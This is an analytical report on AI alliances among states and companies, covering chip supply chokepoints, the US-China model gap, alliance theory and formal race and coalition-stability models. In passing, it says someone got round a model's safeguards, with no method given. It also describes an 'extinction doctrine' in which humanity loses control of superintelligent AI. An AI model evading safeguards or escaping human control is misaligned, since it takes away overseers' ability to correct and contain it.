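# Alliances and Coalitions Among the Leading AI Powers

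## What an AI coalition is and who has something to bring to one

An AI coalition is a group of states, AI companies or both that coordinates on building, supplying, sharing, withholding or limiting advanced AI. Its members may sign a treaty or only a joint declaration with no legal force. States look for partners because none of them makes everything advanced AI needs. US companies design the leading chips and train the leading models, but a Taiwanese company manufactures the chips on Dutch machines, South Korean companies make most of the memory used with them, and Chinese refineries supply many of the metals. A government therefore usually needs others' cooperation to get more AI for itself or to limit a rival's.

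A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. A chokepoint is an input that so few suppliers can provide that they can withhold it effectively. The chip industry has many chokepoints. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, counts more than 50 points in the supply chain where a single region controls over 65 per cent of the world market.

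### The layers of production

China dominates the first stage of production, minerals. It is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 critical strategic materials, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which compares China with the United States and its partners layer by layer. For rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, the Elcano Royal Institute puts China's share at 69 per cent of mining but almost 90 per cent of refining, so a new mine in Australia does not by itself end a buyer's dependence on Chinese refineries. Even materials needed in small quantities can matter a good deal. China produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, a by-product of zinc used in the core of fibre-optic cable, and AI data centres use far more of that cable than ordinary ones do. China restricted germanium exports in 2023 in response to US chip controls. New rare-earth mines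 elsewhere take roughly eight years to open, which leaves China with this leverage until about the end of the decade.

China, in turn, depends on foreign suppliers for much of its chip-making equipment. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and makes other critical machinery, and the US firm Synopsys and Germany's Siemens sell much of the software for designing chips. China is reducing its dependence, but unevenly. Foreign toolmakers still hold about three quarters of the Chinese market, but Rhodium Group finds that the five largest of them had their sales there shrink at an annual rate of 3 per cent over seven quarters from mid-2024, while the five largest Chinese toolmakers grew at 36 per cent. The most successful of the Chinese companies, Naura, makes nearly every kind of tool except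 lithography machines.

Chip manufacturing depends heavily on one company, TSMC of Taiwan, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Taiwan had 70 per cent of the contract chip-making market in 2025, according to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade reported in The Asset's *AI rewires trade*. That share understates Taiwan's position in AI because the market includes much simpler chips. China's best manufacturers, Huawei and SMIC, can make 7-nanometre chips (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than that is over 11 times their total 7-nanometre capacity.

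Memory gets less attention than fabrication and may constrain China more. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have roughly 85 per cent of the market, and the US company Micron has the rest. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on the AI industry, estimated in May 2026 that this memory makes up 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips. Under favourable assumptions, Chinese factories could make the processors for about 6 million Huawei AI chips in 2027, but the number of finished chips depends on the memory supply. The United States and its partners no longer sell this memory to China, and China's leading memory maker, CXMT, has yet to prove itself capable of mass-producing it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output of AI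 computing power at under 4 per cent of the output of Nvidia, the leading US chip designer, and estimates that the share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

Most of the chips end up in American data centres. The same institute estimates from customs records that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China, including the chips that China makes, and some 18 per cent to everyone else. Other estimates differ in what they count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share at about an eighth of the world total because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad through the cloud. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* sorts compute by owner and leaves out smuggled chips. Smuggling is hard to measure. Epoch AI's middle estimate is the equivalent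 of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, perhaps a third of all the compute in China, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Counting rented or smuggled chips still leaves China far below the American figure.

China has the advantage in energy. Rhodium Group projects that by 2030 it will have electricity for about 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double what the United States will have. Huawei's best system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so this is equivalent to about 110 gigawatts of data centres running Nvidia's system. That would still be enough to match American compute if China had enough chips, which it does not. American companies have the chips but are waiting for grid connections.

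Talent and capital are harder to divide up. The Economist's count of top AI researchers, reproduced in MUFG's bank newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026), puts China and the United States ahead of all other countries, but it counts researchers by where they work, which can change. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China lags in talent because it lags in compute, since researchers go where they can run experiments. If he is right, a coalition that supplies compute will also attract talent. The United States has a clear lead in capital. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites the Stanford index's figure of $285.9 billion for private US investment, and US firms spent ten times as much as Chinese firms on data centres in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. The sovereign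 wealth funds of the United Arab Emirates are among the largest pools of money outside the two leading countries.

Rhodium Group concludes that China is the only country with a credible path to making nearly the whole chain by itself, whereas American strength depends on partners. This seems right about the chain as it stands. But the comparison adds up the shares of a bloc that Rhodium calls the "G7+", which includes the whole European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Mexico and Israel, among others. That total only measures power if the members act together, and it is uncertain whether they would.

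### How far China is behind, and what "lead" means

The figures differ most at the model layer. The longest series comes from Epoch AI, whose capabilities index combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. From 2023 through December 2025, when the data end, every model at the top of that index came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Two government tests cover 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), tested only cyber skills and found that leading open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that others can run them, performed like closed models from four to seven months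 earlier. The best open-weight models it tested were Chinese. A reasonable estimate of the lag in mid-2026 is therefore four to eight months, with a longer lag on extended cyber operations.

Yet the Stanford index describes the gap as "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) gives the figure behind that description, a 2.7 per cent lead for the best American model in March 2026. Part of the disagreement is about units, because a small percentage difference in scores can correspond to a lag of many months. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, about 5 per cent below the 152.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out ten days later. But OpenAI's smaller o4-mini had already reached 144.9 in April, seven and a half months before DeepSeek-V3.2.

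Who chooses the tests also matters. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly level with current American models, while CAISI, using private tests, found it closer to the older GPT-5. V4 nearly matched the best models in mathematics but not in abstract reasoning or software. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and Anthropic's newer Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by the commentator scaling01 (2026). It also ranked above Opus 4.8 for text on Arena, where users vote on models' answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this ranking as a sign that the American lead of six to 12 months may have collapsed.

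K3 did much worse on cyber exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as a possible reason. CAISI attaches a wide margin of error to the result because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The two governments' testers also disagree on whether the gap is growing, with CAISI's series up to DeepSeek V4 showing it widening and the British series showing it narrowing. CAISI's comparison of V4 covers publicly released models, so it excludes any that laboratories have kept private.

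Analysts disagree about which kind of AI lead matters. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that model scores are the wrong thing for Washington to watch and that the American advantage lies in total compute. Rhodium Group describes China as competing "on a different axis", with the aim of spreading cheap, nearly-frontier models through its economy and abroad. In 2025, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for open-weight models, against 31 per cent for American ones. Downloads are a weak measure of use, and they bring in little money. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Which lead matters more depends on how the technology develops. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, if value stays with ever larger and more expensive models, whoever controls the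 frontier will dominate. If models become a commodity that is good enough for most purposes, cheap manufacturing will matter more, and China will become the more attractive partner.

### What a coalition can be for

Coalitions built on these layers can have five purposes, and one agreement may serve several of them. Supply is the most familiar. The United States has signed mining agreements with Australia and Japan, and Pax Silica, the US-led declaration of December 2025 on chip supply chains, has the same purpose. In a denial coalition, suppliers agree to withhold a technology from a rival. For example, the Netherlands and Japan aligned their export rules with American ones, and ASML stopped selling its advanced lithography machines to China. In joint development, members pool money or knowledge to build something each would struggle to build alone. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023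 aimed to double Europe's share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030, but the Elcano Royal Institute finds that member states competed with one another for factories.

Access means using technology that somebody else makes. Under the American AI Export Program, the US government organises groups of US companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package, from chips to applications, with diplomatic and financial support. Buyers then depend on the supplier's continued goodwill. In 2026, days after Fable 5 launched, someone found a way round its safeguards, and an export-control shutdown then cut off every user. This made open-weight models more attractive, since nobody can revoke a copy that a customer has already downloaded.

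The fifth purpose, restraint, is the only one that can make sense between enemies. A restraint pact is an agreement to limit certain AI development or uses. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a mild example. It ties the use of AI to human rights, and states from outside Europe helped negotiate it.

These purposes can conflict. Denial costs the suppliers sales. Giving customers access can undo denial, because they may pass the goods on. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this mismatch consistent with large-scale chip smuggling.

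### The possible groupings

Five arrangements are worth comparing. The United States could lead a group of chip-making allies and their customers. China could lead another group, perhaps through the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in 2025. Middle powers could form a coalition that includes neither country. The United States and China could agree on mutual restraint, and AI developers could form their own groups.

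| Configuration | What it would control | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| US-led group | Frontier models, most compute, chip design; also lithography, fabrication and memory if the allies that make them take part | Refined minerals, magnets, spare electricity |
| China-led group | Refined minerals, magnets, device manufacturing, electricity, popular open-weight models | Advanced lithography, leading-edge fabrication, high-bandwidth memory |
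| Middle-power group | Lithography, fabrication and most memory if the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea join; otherwise markets, rules, capital and some minerals | Frontier models, most compute |
| US-China restraint pact | The leading models of both countries and about four fifths of compute | Authority over suppliers in third countries; any way to recall published open-weight models |
| Groupings of developers | The models, the knowledge of how to build them, the timing of releases | Legal authority, chip fabrication |

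The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea appear in the table twice, and the American group is much weaker without them. But they are not entirely free to choose, because the US Foreign Direct Product Rule restricts foreign companies from selling China products made with even a little American technology. A state can therefore host a chokepoint without having full use of it.

Whether such states are "middle powers" depends on the definition. Scholars of international relations have never settled on one, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Some go by military and material strength, others by regional influence or by how a state behaves in international institutions. Writers on AI have often used the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues think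 this leaves out countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, whose rules on AI may matter, so they define the group as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how others deploy the models. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though outside estimates put the computing used below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold the study borrows from Californian law.

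Defining middle powers by what they lack suits a study of regulation. It is less useful for studying bargaining, because it groups Kenya with South Korea even though only South Korea could halt the production of AI chips. In this report, a middle power is a state other than the United States and China with significant AI resources or influence. Those resources vary so much among middle powers that the label alone is little help in judging what a group of them could do.

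## What alliance theory predicts

Predicting who will join whom takes more than a list of who holds which chokepoint. Political scientists and economists have studied how coalitions form since the 1960s, mostly with armies in mind, and their theories can be applied to AI with some care. The theories explain why a coalition would tend to form, shrink or break, but not how likely each outcome is. Most of them also treat each state as a single calculating actor, which leaves out the companies that own the models and much of the machinery.

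### Whom states join

The traditional view is that states ally against the strongest state. In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), Stephen Walt explained that allying with the dominant power means trusting in "its continued benevolence", so it is safer to join states that cannot dominate their allies. But power alone does not explain why most other industrial countries sided with the United States during the Cold War, when it was always stronger than the Soviet Union. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), which draws on Middle Eastern diplomacy between 1955 and 1979, Walt argued that states balance against threats. A state is more threatening if it is powerful, close by, well armed for attack and apparently aggressive. Walt makes an exception for very weak states, which are more likely to "bandwagon", or join the side that threatens them.

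If states balanced against power alone, the rest of the world would align against the United States, where most of the compute is. If they balance against threats, alignments should vary by region. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are close to China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, so they should stay with Washington even if it treats them rather badly. The Netherlands has less to fear from China and so less reason to put up with bad treatment, although it relies on American protection against Russia. Distance matters less for a cyber-attack than for an invasion, so perceived intentions should matter more in AI than they did in Walt's cases.

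Intentions can change quickly. In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt (2026) describes the United States under Donald Trump as a dominant power that tries to gain more than its partner from every deal. Such a power prefers a deal in which its partner loses to one in which both sides gain but the partner gains more. Walt thinks this approach may work for a time but must fail in the long run, because other states can find ways to depend less on Washington in a world with several great powers.

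That forecast is hard to apply to AI because the only other supplier of nearly-frontier models is China, which several American allies fear more. Balancing coalitions are also difficult to organise even when states have a motive, as Walt conceded on the International Security Podcast. If a leader threatens its allies, they will probably start balancing with easier steps than a counter-alliance, such as open-weight models, data centres at home and hedging, which means keeping ties with rival powers so as not to depend on either.

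*Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) argued that states often join the stronger side because they expect to gain from it, not only out of fear. This fits countries that control no chokepoint and have no quarrel with either leading power. They will side with whichever power offers cheap compute, and they can switch if they get a better offer because they have no other reason to stay.

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes two fears that allies have about each other. One is abandonment, in which a partner fails to help when needed. The other is entrapment, in which a partner's quarrel draws an ally into a conflict it did not want. A firmer commitment makes abandonment less likely but entrapment more likely.

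Both fears apply to AI. An ally can lose its access to chips or models, as allied users did in the export-control shutdown of June 2026. An ally that joins a denial coalition can also suffer retaliation from the target. For a chipmaker's government, that retaliation might be a Chinese ban on exports of a metal that the chipmaker cannot buy elsewhere.

Which partner has to promise more depends on what Snyder called the balance of dependence. Before 1914, France strengthened its alliance with Russia by increasing its own commitment, but strengthened its tie with Britain by getting Britain to commit itself. France had more bargaining power over Britain than over Russia. Snyder also observed that a vague commitment gives a state more power over its ally, but less over its adversary, than a firm one does. This suggests that a leading AI power will prefer joint declarations to treaties, at least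 while its partners need it more than it needs them. But if vague commitments make a rival doubt that the coalition will hold, the rival has a reason to wait for it to fall apart.

### Who pays, and how many to let in

The standard economic account of who pays for an alliance comes from *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966), which treats an alliance as the producer of a collective good. A good is collective if nobody who shares the goal can be excluded from the benefit, or if an extra beneficiary adds little or no cost. Deterrence meets both conditions. If an alliance deters an invasion, a member that spent nothing is as safe as one that spent a great deal.

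"An Economic Theory of Alliances" gives an example of two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that can buy defence at the same price. Each country buys until one more unit is worth less to it than the unit costs. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy a large amount and Little Atlantis a small one. When they ally, each benefits from both countries' purchases, so both have more defence than they would pay for and both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total falls to the amount it would have bought alone. Little Atlantis wants no more than that, so it buys nothing. The result is less extreme if the model accounts for free protection making a country richer, but the larger country still pays more than its share of the benefit, and the alliance still buys too little defence.

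NATO's figures for 1964 roughly fit the prediction that larger allies spend a larger share of their national product on defence. The United States spent 9.0 per cent, West Germany 5.5 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent, but Portugal, also a small country, spent 7.7 per cent. The tendency to rely on a larger ally also weakens in an emergency. In the Second World War, Britain kept up its own effort between 1941 and 1944 although American mobilisation was giving it more and more free protection.

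A denial coalition produces this kind of good. If China cannot buy advanced lithography machines, the benefit goes to every state that fears Chinese AI, including those that gave up no sales. The United States values the result most, so the theory predicts that it will bear the largest share of the cost while others act slowly and reluctantly. Zeckhauser later pointed to a parallel in OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. When OPEC had to cut production to keep the price up, Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, made disproportionately deep cuts.

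In the Atlantis model, one country's spending can replace another's. But American spending cannot replace Dutch export licensing, because the Dutch company could still sell the machine. The leader therefore cannot make up the shortfall by doing more itself. It has to compensate the supplier for lost sales with money, access or protection, or force it to comply. The Foreign Direct Product Rule is a way to force compliance that is cheaper than compensation but, on Walt's reasoning, makes the leader look more like a threat.

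Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described exploitation in the other direction. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they argued that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can cut an adversary off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) applies this to AI, where the hub may be a country that refines nearly all of some metal and the weapon is often an export licence. Cloud computing also has the panopticon effect, since the provider can see who is renting how much.

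In Olson and Zeckhauser's alliance, then, small members exploit the large one, while in Farrell and Newman's network the state at the hub exploits everyone else. Both can happen in the same coalition, depending on whether it can exclude members that do not contribute from a given benefit. All members benefit from a weaker China whether or not they contribute, but the coalition can easily refuse a country chips or an AI model. A sensible policy for the leader is therefore to give access to chips and models to countries that help deny technology to China.

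William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that when players compete for a fixed prize, they form coalitions just large enough to win, because every extra member takes a share. For example, four states might have 45, 25, 20 and 10 per cent of some resource, where any group with more than 60 per cent wins and divides the prize in proportion to what its members bring. The leader does best with the third state. Together they have 65 per cent of the resource, and the leader gets 69 per cent of the prize, compared with 45 per cent if everybody joins. Snyder drew the related conclusion that the smaller partner can bargain for more by joining a weaker group and making it the winner than by joining one that is already winning.

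This conflicts with what the chip industry needs. Riker adds up the weights of a coalition's members, but a supply chain works only if every link is present. A group with American designs and Taiwanese factories but no lithography machines cannot make leading chips, so it has no gains to divide. The smallest coalition that can make them is therefore already fairly large, and it has reason to admit spare suppliers that Riker would have counted as surplus. The likely compromise is a wide group for minerals, tools and components, with a narrower group inside it that shares the frontier models.

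The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an inner group of this kind, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would get the most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them. According to the paper, this might reduce the number of frontier projects from four to one. Countries outside the partnership would still supply it.

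### An ally whose chokepoint is losing value

Suppliers in that position face a problem that James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is destructive and expensive, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is a commitment problem. If one state is about to become much stronger, it cannot credibly promise to keep the current bargain later, so the declining state may fight while it still can. A supplier may refuse to supply a friendly state for the same reason.

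Suppose an ally's main firm makes a machine that the coalition's leader needs for its AI chips. Going without the machine would cost the leader $10 billion a year, and developing a replacement would take eight years. A refusal to supply the machine would then cost the leader $80 billion today, $40 billion in four years if work on the replacement goes to plan, and nothing after eight. In general, the threat is worth *v* × (*T* − *t*), where *v* is the yearly loss, *T* the number of years needed to develop a replacement and *t* the number of years already gone. This is the upper limit on what the ally can get from the leader. It cannot get the full amount, because refusing to sell would also cost it revenue.

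Now suppose the leader offers $5 billion a year for 20 years, or $100 billion in total. Of that, $60 billion falls due after the leader has stopped needing the machine, when its only reason to pay is goodwill.

The ally will have difficulty estimating *T*. Besides market share, *T* depends on the cost of switching, the time needed to qualify a new supplier, inventories and the time needed to build new capacity, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Advanced AI might shorten several of these times if it speeds up engineering. In that case, the ally's machines would contribute to their own replacement, because they help make the chips used to train the AI models.

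Two things favour the ally. First, the yearly loss *v* may grow for a while. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half a year, so a leader that needs ever more chips may become more dependent before it becomes less so. Second, the leader still has an interest in the ally after it has a replacement. Snyder noted that the United States did not need its European allies for its own defence but still had a strategic interest in keeping them out of Soviet hands. Similarly, a leader with its own lithography machines would still want to keep the Dutch ones from China. That interest lasts until China can make equivalent machines, or until the leader is so far ahead that it no longer cares.

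Even so, the ally should not wait for a better moment to bargain, because it cannot know when its leverage will peak. It also should not threaten lightly to cut off supplies. China's toolmakers have grown quickly under foreign restrictions, and a leader that had once been cut off would likewise hurry to develop its own replacements. The ally may also be unable to carry out the threat if it depends on the leader for defence, as Taiwan and South Korea do.

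The ally should ask now for things the leader would find hard to take back later. A promise of future access is the weakest option, as Britain learned when the McMahon Act of 1946 ended its nuclear collaboration with the United States. Better options are money paid in advance, data centres on the ally's own soil, trained engineers, and copies of trained models that the ally can run itself. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly recommend that states without frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access, secure control over the machines that run the models, and keep open-weight models as a reserve.

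These are only partial answers, because a copy of this year's model loses value if next year's is far better. An ally that expects rapid progress should also want a claim that grows with the leader's capability, such as a fixed share of new compute. The leader could still break such an agreement, but if the chips are already in the ally's territory, it would have to do so openly and by force.

### Whether rules can reassure a weaker ally

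Institutionalists would find this too pessimistic. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international institutions help states cooperate even without a dominant power to enforce the rules. They make cheating easier to detect, and they bring states together so often that a reputation for keeping promises becomes valuable. G. John Ikenberry, in *After Victory* (2001), explained why a dominant state might accept limits on its own power. The winner of a great war knows that its power is at its peak and will decline. By accepting rules and giving weaker states a voice, it gets an order that they will keep supporting after that decline. American conduct after 1945 is the main example, and even Walt contrasts the "benevolent hegemon" of that period with the predatory one of today.

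This is a good reply when power shifts slowly. An ally with an eight-year lead in some machine has time to use a dispute procedure, and a leader that expects to need allies for decades will want to protect its reputation. But the argument depends on the leader expecting to need them for that long. Suppose breaking a promise would gain the leader $20 billion at once and cost it $5 billion a year in lost cooperation. It should keep the promise if it expects to need its partners for more than four years. If it expects AI to make them unnecessary in two, breaking the promise would cost it only $10 billion, so the lost cooperation is not enough reason to keep it.

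Ikenberry's motive for restraint holds up less well. In his account, the winning state accepts limits on its power because it expects to decline. A state that believes it is about to gain a permanent lead expects the opposite, so it has little reason to make concessions for support it will not need. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) acknowledge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that advanced AI could make it easier to monitor agreements or bind a state to its word. But this help would arrive along with the shift in power, and the ally needs the commitment before then. The institutionalist reply therefore probably fails in a fast shift, except where the rules depend on something physical that the weaker state controls.

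### How beliefs about AI change the predictions

Experts disagree about whether a fast shift is coming, and states will choose partners according to what they believe about it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first state or company to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every field) to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of such a system. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to do much of people's work without upsetting the basic order of states and markets.

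Staff at ControlAI, a campaign group, and the company Conjecture wrote the paper, and they argue for international limits on AI. Their sorting of experts into three doctrines is still useful, though they admit that many don't fit neatly. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, appears under all three.

If the dominance doctrine is right, Riker's small coalition makes sense, because the prize is nearly fixed and sharing it widely means sharing control. The doctrine rests on the idea that once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead keeps growing and allies that join late have nothing left to offer.

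Some adherents hope for a peaceful version in which a coalition of democracies wins the race and then promises China and others non-interference and a share of the benefits if they don't build such systems. This is a clear case of Fearon's problem. The promise would come from a state that no longer needed anything from the other side, and a rival that foresaw this would have its best chance of stopping the coalition before it won. The coalition's junior members would depend on the same promise. They also could not be sure who would be making it, because whoever controlled the system might seize power at home, as Amadori and colleagues warn.

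Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme: policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, strikes might not eliminate the programme, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But they think the risk of attack would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

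Under the extinction doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first loses along with everyone else, so there is no prize to divide and rivals have a reason to sign a restraint pact. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the choice between racing and cooperating the central question of the geopolitics of superintelligence, and note proposals for a single international project or a worldwide moratorium. A restraint pact would have to include every state capable of building superintelligence, enemies as well as like-minded allies, because one defector could undo it.

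The replacement doctrine implies the most ordinary coalitions. If AI is an important but ordinary technology, members can share the gains from trade, argue over costs as NATO members do, and rely on institutions to settle disputes. Hedging is also safer, because a country that picks the slower partner loses some growth but not its independence. Wide supply agreements are the natural form for these coalitions, and a country that leaves one faces economic loss more than danger.

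Governments may disagree on any of this, even within one coalition. Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. A leading state that believes AI will bring dominance will offer a lot for a chokepoint today. An ally that sees AI as an ordinary technology may accept less for its chokepoint than it could have gotten, and realize this only when it has nothing left to bargain with.

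## Formal models and simulation games

Formal models go further than alliance theory by giving each player a set of choices and a payoff for every outcome, so analysts can calculate when a member will leave or a rival will speed up. Simulation games instead have people play the governments and companies. In both, the designers decide who counts as a player, and that decision affects the results at least as much as the numbers do.

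### Races between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by being careless. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

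A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. If *µ* is large, a team gains little by skimping.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think AI research is close to this, because teams know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when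 the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at total safety if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make everyone less careful.

If each team knows only its own capability, the strong teams are careful and the weak ones gamble. If everyone knows everything, all that matters is the gap between the top two teams. The leader sets its safety at the gap divided by *e*, the point at which the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own safety to compete. With *µ* = 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster:

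| What the teams know | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 80% | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own | 83% | 67% | 72% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 83% | 67% | 67% | 42% |

These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real AI developers, but comparing them is useful. The race is safest when teams know nothing, and more dangerous when they learn how close a rival is. This does not necessarily contradict Keohane, who thought institutions help because they let states see what others are doing. He had in mind knowledge of whether a partner has kept a promise, although an inspector in a data centre would probably learn both that and how close a rival is.

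A merger in this model simply removes a team. If five fully hostile teams become four, the risk in the top row falls from 80 to 75 per cent, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. The one exception they found is that more teams can be safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 1.3 per cent with five teams and 3.0 per cent with two.

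The merged team is no stronger than its parts, however, whereas states usually form AI coalitions to become stronger. To add this gain to the full-information case, suppose three fully hostile teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The gap at the top is 0.3, so the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If the second and third teams merge and reach 0.8, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 per cent. If the leader instead absorbs the second team, the gap widens to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 per cent, even if the leader gains no capability. On this reasoning, a coalition around the frontrunner makes the race safer and a coalition of followers makes it more dangerous, unless the followers stay too far behind to affect the risk.

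The model also gives every pair of teams the same enmity. A real coalition is likely to reduce enmity among its members and increase it towards outsiders, particularly if its purpose is denial. If five teams with *e* = 0.5 merge into three blocs with *e* = 1, the risk in the top row rises from 60 to 67 per cent.

### When members stay in a coalition

Economists have a standard test of whether a coalition will last. Claude d'Aspremont and his co-authors devised it in 1983 for cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high, and Scott Barrett applied it to environmental treaties in 1994. Let *M*(*k*) be what a member gets when the coalition has *k* members, and *O*(*k*) what an outsider gets. The coalition is internally stable if *M*(*k*) ≥ *O*(*k* − 1), so that no member would do better by leaving while the others stay. It is externally stable if *O*(*k*) ≥ *M*(*k* + 1), so that no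 outsider would do better by joining. When the members differ, the test must be applied to each one separately.

Outsiders often do well because, as in Olson and Zeckhauser's alliance, they share the benefit without contributing. Barrett's best-known result is that, in a model with this incentive to stay out, a treaty can keep many members only if it achieves little more than they would have achieved without it. When cooperation would bring large gains, the stable treaty has few members.

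A denial coalition can avoid this free-rider problem if every member controls a chokepoint. In a hypothetical example, a leader and two allies withhold a technology from a rival. Full denial is worth 30 to the leader and 10 to each ally, and each of the three loses 6 in sales by withholding. If any one of them sells, the rival gets what it needs and nobody gains anything. If the others keep withholding, an ally therefore nets 4 by staying and nothing by leaving.

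By contrast, an ally whose departure would destroy only a fifth of the gains would get 8 by leaving and 4 by staying, so it would leave unless it were given another 4. A leader should therefore expect more free-riding from useful but replaceable partners than from indispensable ones.

But the rival will look for substitutes. Suppose it can make or buy elsewhere a share *r* of the denied goods, and that this reduces the gains by the same share but leaves the costs unchanged. An ally then nets 10(1 − *r*) − 6, which reaches zero at *r* = 0.4. Above that, the ally stays only if the leader covers its loss with a side payment. The leader can afford this as long as the three countries together at least break even, which requires 50(1 − *r*) ≥ 18, or *r* ≤ 0.64.

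| Share the rival can replace | Each ally's net gain | Leader's net gain before side payments | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.64 | −2.4 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −3 | 3 | −3 |

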